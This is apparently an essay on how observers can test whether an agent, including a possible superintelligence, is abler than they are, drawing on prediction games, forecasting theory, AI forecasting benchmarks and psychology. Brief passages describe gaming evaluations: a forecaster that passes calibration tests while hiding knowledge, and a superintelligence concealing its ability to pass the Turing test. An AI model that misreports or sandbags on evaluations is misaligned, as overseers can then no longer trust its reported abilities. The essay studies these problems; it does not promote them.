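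It follows that a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be roughly that complex itself. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would be simple enough to be one it should learn. Legg counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. He also showed that predictors of roughly the necessary complexity exist, but that beyond some level no fixed set of axioms is enough to prove that any particular predictor is that powerful.

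If an observer knew that an agent could learn every pattern up to a high level of complexity, they could conclude that the agent was complex. They can't conclude this from the agent's success in predicting one observer's habits. Complexity also isn't the same as ability, because a program can be complex only because it stores a lot of data, such as a telephone directory.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard turned Legg's argument into a game between a predictor and an evader. Both choose 0 or 1 in each round. The predictor wins if the choices match, and the evader wins if they differ. Either can always win if it has time to run the other's program before choosing, but they cannot both do this, since each would have to wait for the other to finish. In 2011 Hibbard proposed a scale based on this game. He sorted evaders into levels by the computing time they could use, and graded an agent by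 the highest level at which it could learn to predict every evader.

An observer could use the same idea to make matching pennies a test for more capable agents. A program would choose heads or tails for them using a secret 20-bit key, which has about a million possible values. Suppose the agent knows the program but not the key. If the program is good, each round rules out about half of the remaining keys, so after 30 rounds probably only the right one is left. An agent that can test a million keys will find it and win from then on. Every extra bit doubles the number of keys, so the observer can make the task as hard as they like while still knowing all the answers. But an agent might succeed only because it has a fast computer, and success would not show that it could predict people.

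In 1993, Elchanan Ben-Porath studied repeated games between finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states whose next move depends only on their current state. He showed that in a game like matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a larger automaton has almost no advantage unless it has exponentially more states than its opponent.

To see why, suppose the smaller machine picks a sequence of ten moves at random and keeps repeating it, which takes ten states. There are 1,024 such sequences, and a predictor that can store any of them needs at least 1,024 states. The gap is smaller when measured in memory, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 states. The predictor needs one bit for each move in the pattern.

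A predictor can remember an opponent's moves without understanding them. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander proves a theorem about a much deeper kind of knowledge. His agents only list the mathematical facts they know. He ranks the agents using ordinals, numbers that continue past the whole numbers, so that after 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1. A computer program can name an ordinal by listing programs that name smaller ones. The ordinal it names is the smallest one greater than all of those. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than all those it can name with a program that it knows names an ordinal.

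Suppose Alice knows a program that lists everything Bob knows, and knows that Bob is never wrong. She can pick out every ordinal that Bob can name and be sure that each is genuine. A program that lists these ordinals is itself a name for an ordinal larger than all of them. Alice can therefore name an ordinal that Bob can't, so her level is higher than his. But Alice may also be at a higher level than Bob without knowing his program or whether he is always right.

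Alexander uses the theorem to question whether machines could keep designing ever more intelligent machines. He argues that a designer would normally know its creation's code and know that the creation was truthful, so the designer would have to be at a higher level than its creation. He allows that two designers might escape this by each keeping half of the code secret from the other. The argument is weakest in claiming that designers know their creations are truthful. DeepMind's engineers wrote the program from which AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go, but they had to watch it play to find out how good its moves were. A designer can know all the code of a learning machine without knowing that its conclusions will be true.

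The theorem doesn't give the observer a practical test either. An agent could predict everything the observer will say without knowing whether any of it is true.

In *more on predicting agents*, Sebastian Benthall proposes comparing two agents by how well each can model the other. Suppose one agent is listing the square numbers and the other can only represent straight lines. After seeing 9 and 16, the second agent predicts 23, but the next number is 25, which an agent that can represent squares would predict. On this view, one agent has an advantage if it can model the other but the other can't model it. The agent also has to compute its prediction in time. The comparison doesn't depend on what either agent wants, so it avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found in judging an agent whose goal is unknown.

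One reader replied that a person may predict everything a rival will do and still lose. For example, if Alice favours teamwork and Bob favours independence, each may know exactly how the other will act and still believe their own approach is better.

Another objection is that people would become harder to surpass by acting at random. By Benthall's standard, nothing counts as more intelligent than a true random number generator, because nothing can predict its output.

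### When the observer finds no pattern

An agent whose choices look random may have reasons too complicated for the observer to follow, or it may be tossing a coin. The observer can begin by checking whether heads and tails are equally common, then whether all pairs are, then all triples. Pavlovic and colleagues give a sequence that passes every such check if it is long enough, made by writing the whole numbers in binary one after another: 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. Anyone who spots the rule can predict the sequence perfectly. Pavlovic and colleagues also suggest a player who chooses at random in every second round and alternates between heads and tails in the others. Half of that player's choices are predictable, but an observer will notice only if they think to look at every second round separately.

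No list of checks will catch every pattern. People also find patterns in real coin tosses, and Pavlovic and colleagues give a way to judge whether a pattern is likely to be a coincidence. The observer first fixes a method for writing sequences in shortened form. Any such method can shorten fewer than one in 1,024 of all possible sequences of 200 tosses by 11 digits or more, because there are far fewer short descriptions than sequences. If the agent's 200 choices shrink that much, they are probably not random. An observer who invents the method after seeing the choices can't rely on this figure.

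Computer scientists call a source of sequences pseudorandom if the observer can't tell it from a truly random one. In the definition that Murty and colleagues use, a source P is pseudorandom for a set of tests D if every test d in D satisfies

$$\left|\Pr_{x\sim P}[d(x)\text{ accepts}] - \Pr_{x\sim U}[d(x)\text{ accepts}]\right| < \varepsilon$$

Here U is a truly random source and ε is a small number, so each test in D accepts sequences from the two sources almost equally often. The definition depends on which tests are in D, so a source may be pseudorandom for someone with pencil and paper but not for someone with a computer. Murty and colleagues argue that claims of intelligence should depend on the examiner in the same way, and that nobody should call a model intelligent without saying which examiners it can satisfy.

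An ordinary phone can turn a secret 128-bit key into millions of digits that, as far as anyone knows, no practical test can distinguish from coin tosses. The observer may therefore be unable to tell a brilliant strategist's choices from the output of a phone or a coin. If the phone's owner later reveals the program and the key, the observer can run them and check that the same digits come out, which shows that the digits were not noise. Coin tosses can't be reproduced from such a short program and key. But the check proves only that a computation took place, which is not a sign of great ability.

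An observer can't tell the three apart by playing matching pennies. Someone who plays at random will win half the rounds on average against either a beginner or a superintelligence, so an observer who wins half the time learns almost nothing about an agent that seems to be choosing at random. Chess is more useful because random moves lose, while a strong player wins with moves the observer can't foresee (Vingean uncertainty).

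A very simple device can make surprising moves that win. *Computers and Automata* describes a machine that Shannon and Edward Moore built to play the board game Hex. The machine represented the two players' pieces as positive and negative charges, and used a network of resistors to find a certain point in the resulting field, where it made its next move. When it moved first, it won about 70% of its games against people, and it often surprised its designers with odd-looking moves that turned out to be sound. Their surprise and the wins together were evidence that the machine was good at Hex, but it had no other abilities.

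Greater ability can also make an agent easier to predict. A reader of Benthall's post pointed out that a small child asked "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "green", whereas an adult will say 4. If the observer knows the right answer, a capable agent that wants to give it is highly predictable. Unpredictability may come from deep reasoning, random choice, ignorance or a different goal, so the observer needs other evidence to tell which.

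### Models trained on human choices

Chess gives clear evidence that predicting people and outperforming them are different skills. In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a chess program designed to make the move a person would make, whether or not it is the best one. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million online games between players of similar strength. Maia predicted about half of people's moves. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, matched at most about two fifths, though it would beat Maia and almost any of those players. An observer who judged the programs' chess strength by how well they predicted people's moves would rank the weaker one higher.

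Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a model meant to predict human choices in general, in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, on the results of 160 psychology experiments. More than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices in these experiments, which included gambling, memory and learning tasks. Centaur predicted the choices of people whose results it had not seen, and in nearly every experiment it did so better than the models psychologists had designed for that kind of task. It also predicted choices well in some tasks that differed from those in its training.

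Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified model of human thinking, but critics doubted that it thinks like a person. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers found that it could recall 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always give one particular answer. A system that understood the new instruction would have predicted that answer, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the data that it could use without understanding the task.

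These criticisms matter less to an observer who only wants to know whether Centaur can predict them. Regularities can be enough for prediction, and Goodfellow predicted thousands of strangers with a few percentages. But Centaur's success is weak evidence of general intelligence, because its training on 10 million recorded choices is a good alternative explanation. A person with the same records and a computer might also predict other people well.

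The observer needs situations for which nobody has much data, such as a newly invented game, to distinguish intelligence from plentiful data. Shannon suggested measuring a machine's learning by the range and complexity of the environments it can adapt to. His own penny-matching machine scores very low by that standard because it can adapt only to people's habits of switching and repeating. An agent that learned to predict people in many unfamiliar games would be much more impressive.

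The observer should also count how many rounds the agent needs to recognise a pattern. Suppose that before each match the observer tosses a coin to choose between two habits, switching 60% of the time or repeating 60% of the time, and uses a random number generator to follow the chosen habit exactly. Even the best statistical method would need about 40 choices to identify the habit with 90% reliability. However intelligent it is, an agent that reliably identifies the habit after five choices must have another source of information, such as the observer's face.

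## Forecasts and the testing of a claimed expert

An observer who cannot judge whether a forecast is sensible can often wait to see whether it comes true, as anyone in Santa Fe could with Goldman's eclipse. Forecasting also requires broader knowledge than a guessing game like matching pennies. An agent that keeps being right about elections, oil prices and epidemics probably knows something about all three.

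The agent has to make its forecast before the event. Researchers sometimes save time by asking an AI system about past events while trying to hide later news from it. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by the forecasting website Metaculus and others, gives reasons to distrust the results. The model may have learnt the outcome in training, or a search engine may have shown it a later article with the wrong date. One system appeared to match a human crowd on 177 past questions, but an informal check with different questions did not reproduce the result.

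### Perfect records without skill

A fraudster can produce a perfect record without knowing anything. He writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share price will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The following week he writes only to the 512 who received the correct forecast, and divides them in the same way. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct forecasts in a row and may pay a lot for the eleventh, which has a 50% chance of being right.

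Each fraudster leaves exactly one person with a perfect record. If nine out of ten people who send such letters are fraudsters, and each genuine expert writes to one person, only one perfect record in ten comes from an expert. The recipient can find out more by asking for ten more forecasts before paying. The fraudster can no longer spread different guesses across 1,024 people, so his chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024.

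The same thing happens without fraud when many people make forecasts and the public hears only about the most successful. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Fair bets leave gamblers, on average, with what they started with, so someone making only fair bets has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of growing their money about 55,000-fold, as he did, however they vary their stakes. But the developer got attention because his return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. If several hundred thousand customers had all gambled for such a fortune, a few could have won it by luck alone. Most people don't gamble like that, so skill is still the likelier explanation, but the evidence for it is much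 weaker than 55,000 to 1.

### Calibration and accuracy

Forecasters usually give probabilities, and one outcome seldom shows that a probability was wrong. If someone gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. Over many days, an observer can check the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster said 70%. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, measure calibration by the average squared distance between the forecasts and the observed frequencies, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0.

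A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Ann gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Ben says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help people decide when to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, shows the difference between them. It is the average squared error of the forecasts,

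$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(p_t - x_t)^2$$

where p is the forecast for day t, and x is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Ann's error is 0.7 on the 30% of days with rain and 0.3 on the others, which gives 0.21. Ben's error is 0.1 on nine days out of ten and 0.9 on the tenth, which gives 0.09.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Allan Murphy's 1973 formula, which splits the score into three parts. The first is how uncertain the weather is, which is 0.21 for both forecasters. The formula adds the calibration error, which is 0 for both, and subtracts the resolution, which measures how well the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. Ann's resolution is 0 and Ben's is 0.12.

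A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance of rain is p but says q can expect a score of p(1 − p) + (p − q)², which is lowest when q equals p. For example, exaggerating a 70% belief to 90% worsens the expected score from 0.21 to 0.25.

Calibration gives no such protection. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can hide some of that knowledge and still pass a calibration test. Suppose Ben sells umbrellas, and people buy one whenever he gives at least a 50% chance of rain. The true chance is 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, so if he is truthful, he sells umbrellas on a quarter of days. If he instead says 50% on all the 90% days and on an equal number of 10% days, he sells umbrellas twice as often. It will rain on half of those days, so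 he is still perfectly calibrated, but his Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.17.

Brier scores are comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions. In a desert town where it rains on 1% of days, someone who forecasts a 1% chance of rain every day scores about 0.01, far better than Ben, without knowing which days are more likely to be rainy.

### How an ignorant forecaster passes a test

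In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can become well calibrated by choosing forecasts partly at random, without even knowing how often it rains.

Chance helps the forecaster even against an opponent who controls the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can use the trick from Legg's proof and always do the opposite of what the forecaster expects, for example by making it rain on every day for which the forecast was 20%. The opponent cannot do this if the forecast depends on a random choice made after the opponent has settled the weather. Foster and Vohra found a way to randomise forecasts so that the calibration error is almost certain to be tiny in the long run, whatever the weather does.

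The obvious response is to use a better test than calibration. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that this will not work if the test lasts a fixed number of days and a true expert is likely to pass it. Suppose the observer decides after 100 days, using any rule they like, provided that someone who knows the true probabilities would pass at least 99% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. The argument then goes as follows:

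1. Treat the test as a game. The forecaster wants to pass. Nature chooses the weather for all 100 days and wants the forecaster to fail.
2. Suppose that Nature has to reveal how likely it is to choose each possible sequence of weather. The forecaster can base the forecasts on those probabilities. This makes the forecaster a true expert, who passes at least 99% of the time.
3. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player in such a game does not lose anything by having to reveal their strategy first, as long as the strategy can include random choices. So the forecaster can do practically as well without knowing Nature's probabilities.
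4. There is therefore a random way of choosing forecasts that passes about 99% of the time whatever the weather. Finding it requires knowledge of the test but none of the weather.

A one-day test shows the same thing. The observer passes the forecaster if it rains after a forecast of 50% or more, or stays dry after a forecast of less than 50%. Anyone who knows the true chance of rain passes at least half the time. Someone who knows nothing can also pass half the time by tossing a coin to choose between forecasts of 90% and 10%.

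Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni, and separately Eran Shmaya, extended the result in 2008 to tests with no time limit. Olszewski and Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) explains that the result covers many standard statistical tests, which use only the expert's actual forecasts and the outcomes. Olszewski's *Calibration and Expert Testing* (2015) surveys the many results of this kind.

The forecasts that let an ignorant forecaster pass the tests in these theorems may be as uninformative as Ann's. The difficulty arises because the tests must pass every true expert, and in some towns an expert can truthfully say only that the chance of rain is 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. An observer who insists on a score below 0.1 will exclude most ignorant forecasters, but will also fail every expert in such a town. In Ben's town, the observer can safely insist on a score near 0.09, because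 Ben has shown that it is possible. An observer testing a supposed superintelligence can often set a similar standard, because a very able agent should at least match the records of the best human forecasters.

### Ways to expose an ignorant forecaster

Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg suggested in 2006 that the observer should ask the forecaster to name, in advance, a small set of endless weather sequences that will include the real one. "Small" has a technical meaning here. The set is made up of a list of pieces, and whatever the weather has been so far, later weather could rule out any given piece for good. An expert who knows that each day has an independent 30% chance of rain can name all the sequences in which the long-run share of wet days is exactly 30%, and the real sequence is practically certain to be among them.

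An ignorant forecaster would fail such a test on all sequences except a small set. But the set on which a real expert passes is small in the same sense, and the real weather falls inside it, so the ignorant forecaster could still pass. The test also cannot have a deadline, because Sandroni's argument applies to any fixed date, so an observer who has to decide this year whether to trust an agent cannot rely on it.

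Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that an observer can reach a verdict in a fixed time by comparing two forecasters, if one of them knows the true probabilities. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) explains that their test uses the likelihood ratio. Each day, the observer divides the probability Ben gave to what happened by the probability Ann gave to it, then multiplies the daily ratios together. If Ann says 30%, Ben says 90% and it rains, the ratio is 3 in Ben's favour (0.9 ÷ 0.3). If Ben says 10% instead and it rains, it is 3 in Ann's favour. Ben gains about 0.41 bits a day on average, so after 20 days the product will typically favour him by about 300 to 1.

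*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes Feinberg and Colin Stewart's approach, which is to check calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. On the days when Ann says 30% and Ben says 90%, they cannot both be right about how often it rains. It rains on 90% of those days, so Ann fails a test that she would have passed alone.

Both methods need an informed forecaster for the comparison. If neither forecaster knows much, the observer learns at most which is the less ignorant.

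That may be enough for an observer to tell whether an agent is more capable than they are, because the observer can be the second forecaster. The observer and the agent each write down their probabilities, and the observer calculates the ratio as before. If the observer's probabilities are correct, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1,000 to 1 in the agent's favour is at most 1 in 1,000, whatever forecasts the agent makes. An agent that gets that far has almost certainly found something the observer missed, though it may be something simple, such as how often it rains.

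Lance Fortnow and Vohra showed that limits on the forecaster's computing power can also help the observer. An ignorant forecaster can always pass in theory, but finding the right random strategy may take an enormous amount of calculation. Suppose the observer writes each wet day as 1 and each dry day as 0. The weather might happen to spell out a huge number followed by one of its prime factors. If it does, the observer fails anyone whose forecasts implied that this was practically impossible. A true expert will almost never fail, because events that an expert rightly calls practically impossible hardly ever happen. But an ignorant forecaster who wants to pass whatever the weather does has to give the factor a reasonable probability, and so has to find it.

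This would stop an ordinary charlatan. A superintelligence might be able to factor the number and so pass without knowing anything about the weather, although factoring it would itself show great ability.

The observer could also ask the forecaster to bet. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the pass mark with a contract whose payment depends on what happens, and examines whether informed forecasters will accept it while uninformed ones refuse. For example, the observer could pay a forecaster £15 a day and take back £100 times that day's squared error. On average, Ben would gain £6 a day and Ann would lose £6. But an overconfident forecaster might accept a losing contract, and an AI agent may not care about money.

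### Truths that most people get wrong

Some questions will never be settled by a future event, so the observer cannot check an answer to them by waiting. The observer can ask a crowd, but the majority may be wrong. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a remedy in *Nature* in 2017. They asked people a question, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and had them predict how many others would say yes. Their method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than people predicted.

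Philadelphia is large and famous, so most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this usually expect most others to get it wrong. Suppose 60% of people say yes and predict, on average, that 80% will agree with them. The other 40% say no, but predict that 75% will say yes. The average prediction is 78%, well above the actual 60%. "Yes" is therefore less popular than people expected, so the method correctly picks "no".

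The general argument compares two possible worlds. Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People who know these figures but are unsure which world they live in will predict a share between 60% and 90%. The method picks "yes" if the actual share is above the average prediction, as 90% would be, and "no" if it is below, as 60% would be.

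Prelec and his colleagues tried the method on American state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesion diagnoses and artwork prices. It made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. The gains in forecasting have been smaller. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues used it in 2020 to forecast football games, basketball games and American elections, and it did slightly better than other ways of combining opinions when the forecasters had proven expertise.

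The method fails if the people who know the truth do not realise how unusual they are. If the 40% who say no in the Philadelphia example expect only 20% of people to say yes, the average prediction falls to 56%, below the actual 60%, and the method wrongly picks yes. It can also favour fringe beliefs. If 98% of people say the Earth is round but expect 99% to say so, the surprisingly popular answer is that it is flat.

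If only one agent knows the truth, its single answer will barely affect the result of a large survey. The observer could still ask the agent to predict how people will answer, and check the prediction. An agent that rejects a common belief but correctly predicts how many people hold it at least understands what it is disagreeing with. This doesn't show that the agent is right, since someone who believes the Earth is flat also knows that most people disagree.

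### AI forecasters and the best humans

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In 2024, 39 of them answered questions for ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to figures collected in *Foresight Arena* (2026), their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.096 and the general public's was 0.121. The best language model scored 0.122 when it could see a crowd's forecast and 0.136 when it could not.

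The gap has narrowed sharply since then. Metaculus regularly compares a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, with a team of the best AI systems on the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The results come from Metaculus and from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
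|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero |

The Pros have never lost to the bots, but their lead in the last two seasons was too small to distinguish from luck. In spring they did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, though the bots' wins were often larger. In the individual rankings, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer.

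These comparisons need many questions because scores vary so much between questions. The spring interval, from 99 questions, implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the Pros' true lead is 1.25 points, Metaculus would need about 1,650 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than five years, and the bots would have been replaced by then. Detecting a 5-point lead would take only about 100 questions. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had the same problem when it compared seven language models on 104 football matches and found no significant difference in any of the 21 pairings.

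On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting competition, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, Hindustan Times reports. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours and beat four companies that had raised over $15 million between them. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and with so many entrants the winner usually needs luck as well as skill. Liang's bot was also leading a separate competition for AIs, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

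The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) makes the broader claim that several systems, including one from the company Cassi AI, are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The data are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a small lead for either humans or AI. The institute acknowledges that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute had already planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

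Half the questions in ForecastBench come from prediction markets and similar sites. Entrants can usually see the market's price, which is in effect the crowd's forecast, so they can score well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, calculates that repeating the price would have scored 70.9, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

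An observer should therefore give an agent credit only for what its forecasts add to the information in the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better once Dominus had allowed for the number of entries. Without that allowance, Cassi's system and the superforecasters looked significantly better, but chance alone would produce about two such results. However, other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the analysis, which makes luck a less likely explanation, so their results are reasonable evidence of skill.

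AI forecasters may also win by being more thorough. A forecaster who has worked with Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. These examples are clearer evidence of speed and breadth of reading than of deeper judgement.

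Most of the questions were also ordinary and resolved within a few months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers want to test forecasts of cause and effect in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Leading human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, and in November proof checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had developed with Claude. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but a long run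 of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence.

Forecasting accuracy also has a limit, and for most questions nobody knows what it is. Weather becomes practically random about 15 days ahead, so beyond that point a superintelligence could do no better than someone who knows the local climate. If Ben's forecasts already use everything that anyone could know about tomorrow's rain, a superintelligence would also score 0.09.

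The observer may learn more by testing how far ahead an agent can forecast accurately. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably at 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could at 60. An agent that did as well three years ahead would clearly outperform both groups, but the observer would have to wait three years to find out.

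## How people judge minds abler than their own

When people meet someone new, they form an impression by watching and listening. Psychologists have measured what these impressions depend on and how accurate they are.

### Good plans and lucky results

An observer can judge an agent by how well it plans or by how well things turn out. In *Plans or Outcomes* (2021), Kryven, Ullman and colleagues separated the two by having people watch agents search mazes for a hidden goal and rate the agents' intelligence. Across three experiments, people used both kinds of evidence and judged the planning even when they did not see whether the search succeeded.

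An earlier version of the task shows how much observers differ. *Outcome or Strategy?* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) used short films of a mouse looking for food in a maze. The mouse knew the layout but not where the food was. Some mice searched efficiently, some kept forgetting where they had been, and some, to represent luck, behaved as if they had a correct hunch about where the food was. Thirty people recruited online rated the mice from 1 to 5, and their ratings fell into two groups.

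| What the mouse did | Strategy group | Outcome group |
|---|---|---|
| Searched efficiently and found the food quickly | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Searched efficiently but found the food late | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Searched less efficiently but had a correct hunch | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Wandered about and forgot where it had been | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Nineteen people judged the mouse mainly by how it searched. The smaller group judged it by how soon it found the food, and when a film stopped before that point, they gave good and bad choices the same ratings. Their approach may have been reasonable, since a mouse that goes straight to the food may have a good sense of smell.

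In the 2021 experiments, the weight people gave to plans and outcomes correlated with their cognitive reflection, the habit of checking the first answer that comes to mind. Kryven reports in her doctoral thesis, *Attributed Intelligence*, that better planners relied more on the mouse's efficiency and weaker planners more on the outcome.

Judging by plans works in these mazes because almost any adult can see how to search them. In a harder task, an observer may underrate a good plan because they do not understand it, as commentators did with AlphaGo's move 37. Outcomes are then a better guide, provided the observer sees enough of them. Suppose one mouse finds the food sooner than another in 70% of mazes. An observer who picks the better searcher from a single race will be wrong 30% of the time, but one who watches 15 races and picks the mouse that won most of them will be wrong only 5% of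 the time.

People also judge an agent's intelligence partly by how it seems to think. In experiments by the psychologist Wim De Neys and colleagues, participants read about people who reached their answers by either slow deliberation or quick intuition. PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* reports that participants rated the slow thinkers as more intelligent, even when both were described as 95% accurate. If two agents are equally accurate, the faster one is if anything more capable, so this preference could lead an observer to underrate a very fast agent. AI models gave almost the same ratings, so asking one for a second opinion would not correct the bias.

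### Weak students mark strong ones

Plato's Socrates claimed that only a physician could examine a physician. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested a similar idea by giving 84 Cornell University students a 20-question grammar test. On average, the 17 students in the bottom quarter outscored about 10% of the group but guessed that they had outscored 61%.

A few weeks later, these 17 and the 19 students in the top quarter each marked five other students' tests, relying on their own knowledge of grammar. The top students' marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, and the bottom students' marks 0.37. If marks and scores follow bell curves, a top student would put two tests in the right order about 73% of the time and a bottom student about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. So the bottom students could recognise better work to some extent,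 but their marks were wrong by about 3.5 questions per test, against 1.8 for the top students.

Everyone then looked at their own test again and estimated how they had done. The top students raised their estimates of their rank, which had been too low. The bottom students did not lower theirs, although the tests they had just marked averaged about four more correct answers than their own.

One possible reason is that students who mark other tests against their own answers always rank their own test first. The top students may have marked the same way and happened to be right. Real students know that some of their answers are guesses, which weakens the effect but does not reverse it.

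Critics have questioned the more famous result, that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. Fortune (2023) explains that measuring people by their rank exaggerates the overestimation. Students in the bottom quarter do better than 12.5% of the group on average, so almost any guess they make will be too high. Suppose every student guesses that they beat 65% of the others. On average, the bottom quarter will overestimate their rank by 52.5 percentage points and the top quarter will underestimate theirs by 22.5, even though the weak students have no special difficulty judging themselves.

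This criticism hardly affects the marking experiment, where students judged other people's work and the researchers compared the marks with true scores. But the experiment was small, with 36 students marking five tests each, and the difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant. An experiment of this size could also have missed a small drop in the weak students' opinions of themselves, although their estimates rose slightly if they changed at all.

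### When the other person is clearly better

David Dunning argued in 2015 that people spot those who know less than they do more reliably than those who know more. He compared unrecognised experts to Cassandra, the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. An observer can usually say what is wrong with an answer worse than their own, but may mistake a better answer for an error.

Great ability may lower people's opinion of someone. In 2017, John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton reported on 379 middle managers who had taken an intelligence test and whose colleagues had rated their leadership. The ratings rose with the managers' IQ up to about 120, then fell. Simonton had predicted a peak about 18 IQ points above the average of the people being led, partly because followers struggle to understand a leader who is much cleverer than they are.

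These colleagues were rating leadership rather than intelligence. They may have seen how clever the managers were and still not liked the way they led. The result is a reason not to use popularity or perceived leadership as a measure of ability, but it doesn't show that people fail to notice high intelligence.

Strangers can judge intelligence better than chance within the normal human range. In 1993, Peter Borkenau and Anette Liebler filmed people reading a short text aloud. Strangers who watched the films with sound gave intelligence ratings that correlated with the readers' test scores. Correlations in this kind of research are often around 0.3, enough for a stranger to pick the more intelligent of two people about 60% of the time.

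Clear, fluent speech is a useful sign of a person's intelligence because people who speak and read well also tend to do better on intelligence tests. Fluency is much less useful for judging a language model, which can write fluently about a subject whether or not its answers are right.

### Passing for human

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,023 games of this kind, each limited to five minutes. The judges were students and people recruited online.

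| Program | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

GPT-4.5 passed as human twice as often when it was given a persona, which instructed it to behave like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, writes very short replies and does not know much about the world. The persona did not add to the model's abilities. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules, did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable language model. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI.

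Judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while 61% included small talk. When judges decided a partner was human because the partner didn't know something, they were usually right. A superintelligence that answered every question as well as it could would therefore fail quickly. To pass as human, it would have to hide most of its ability.
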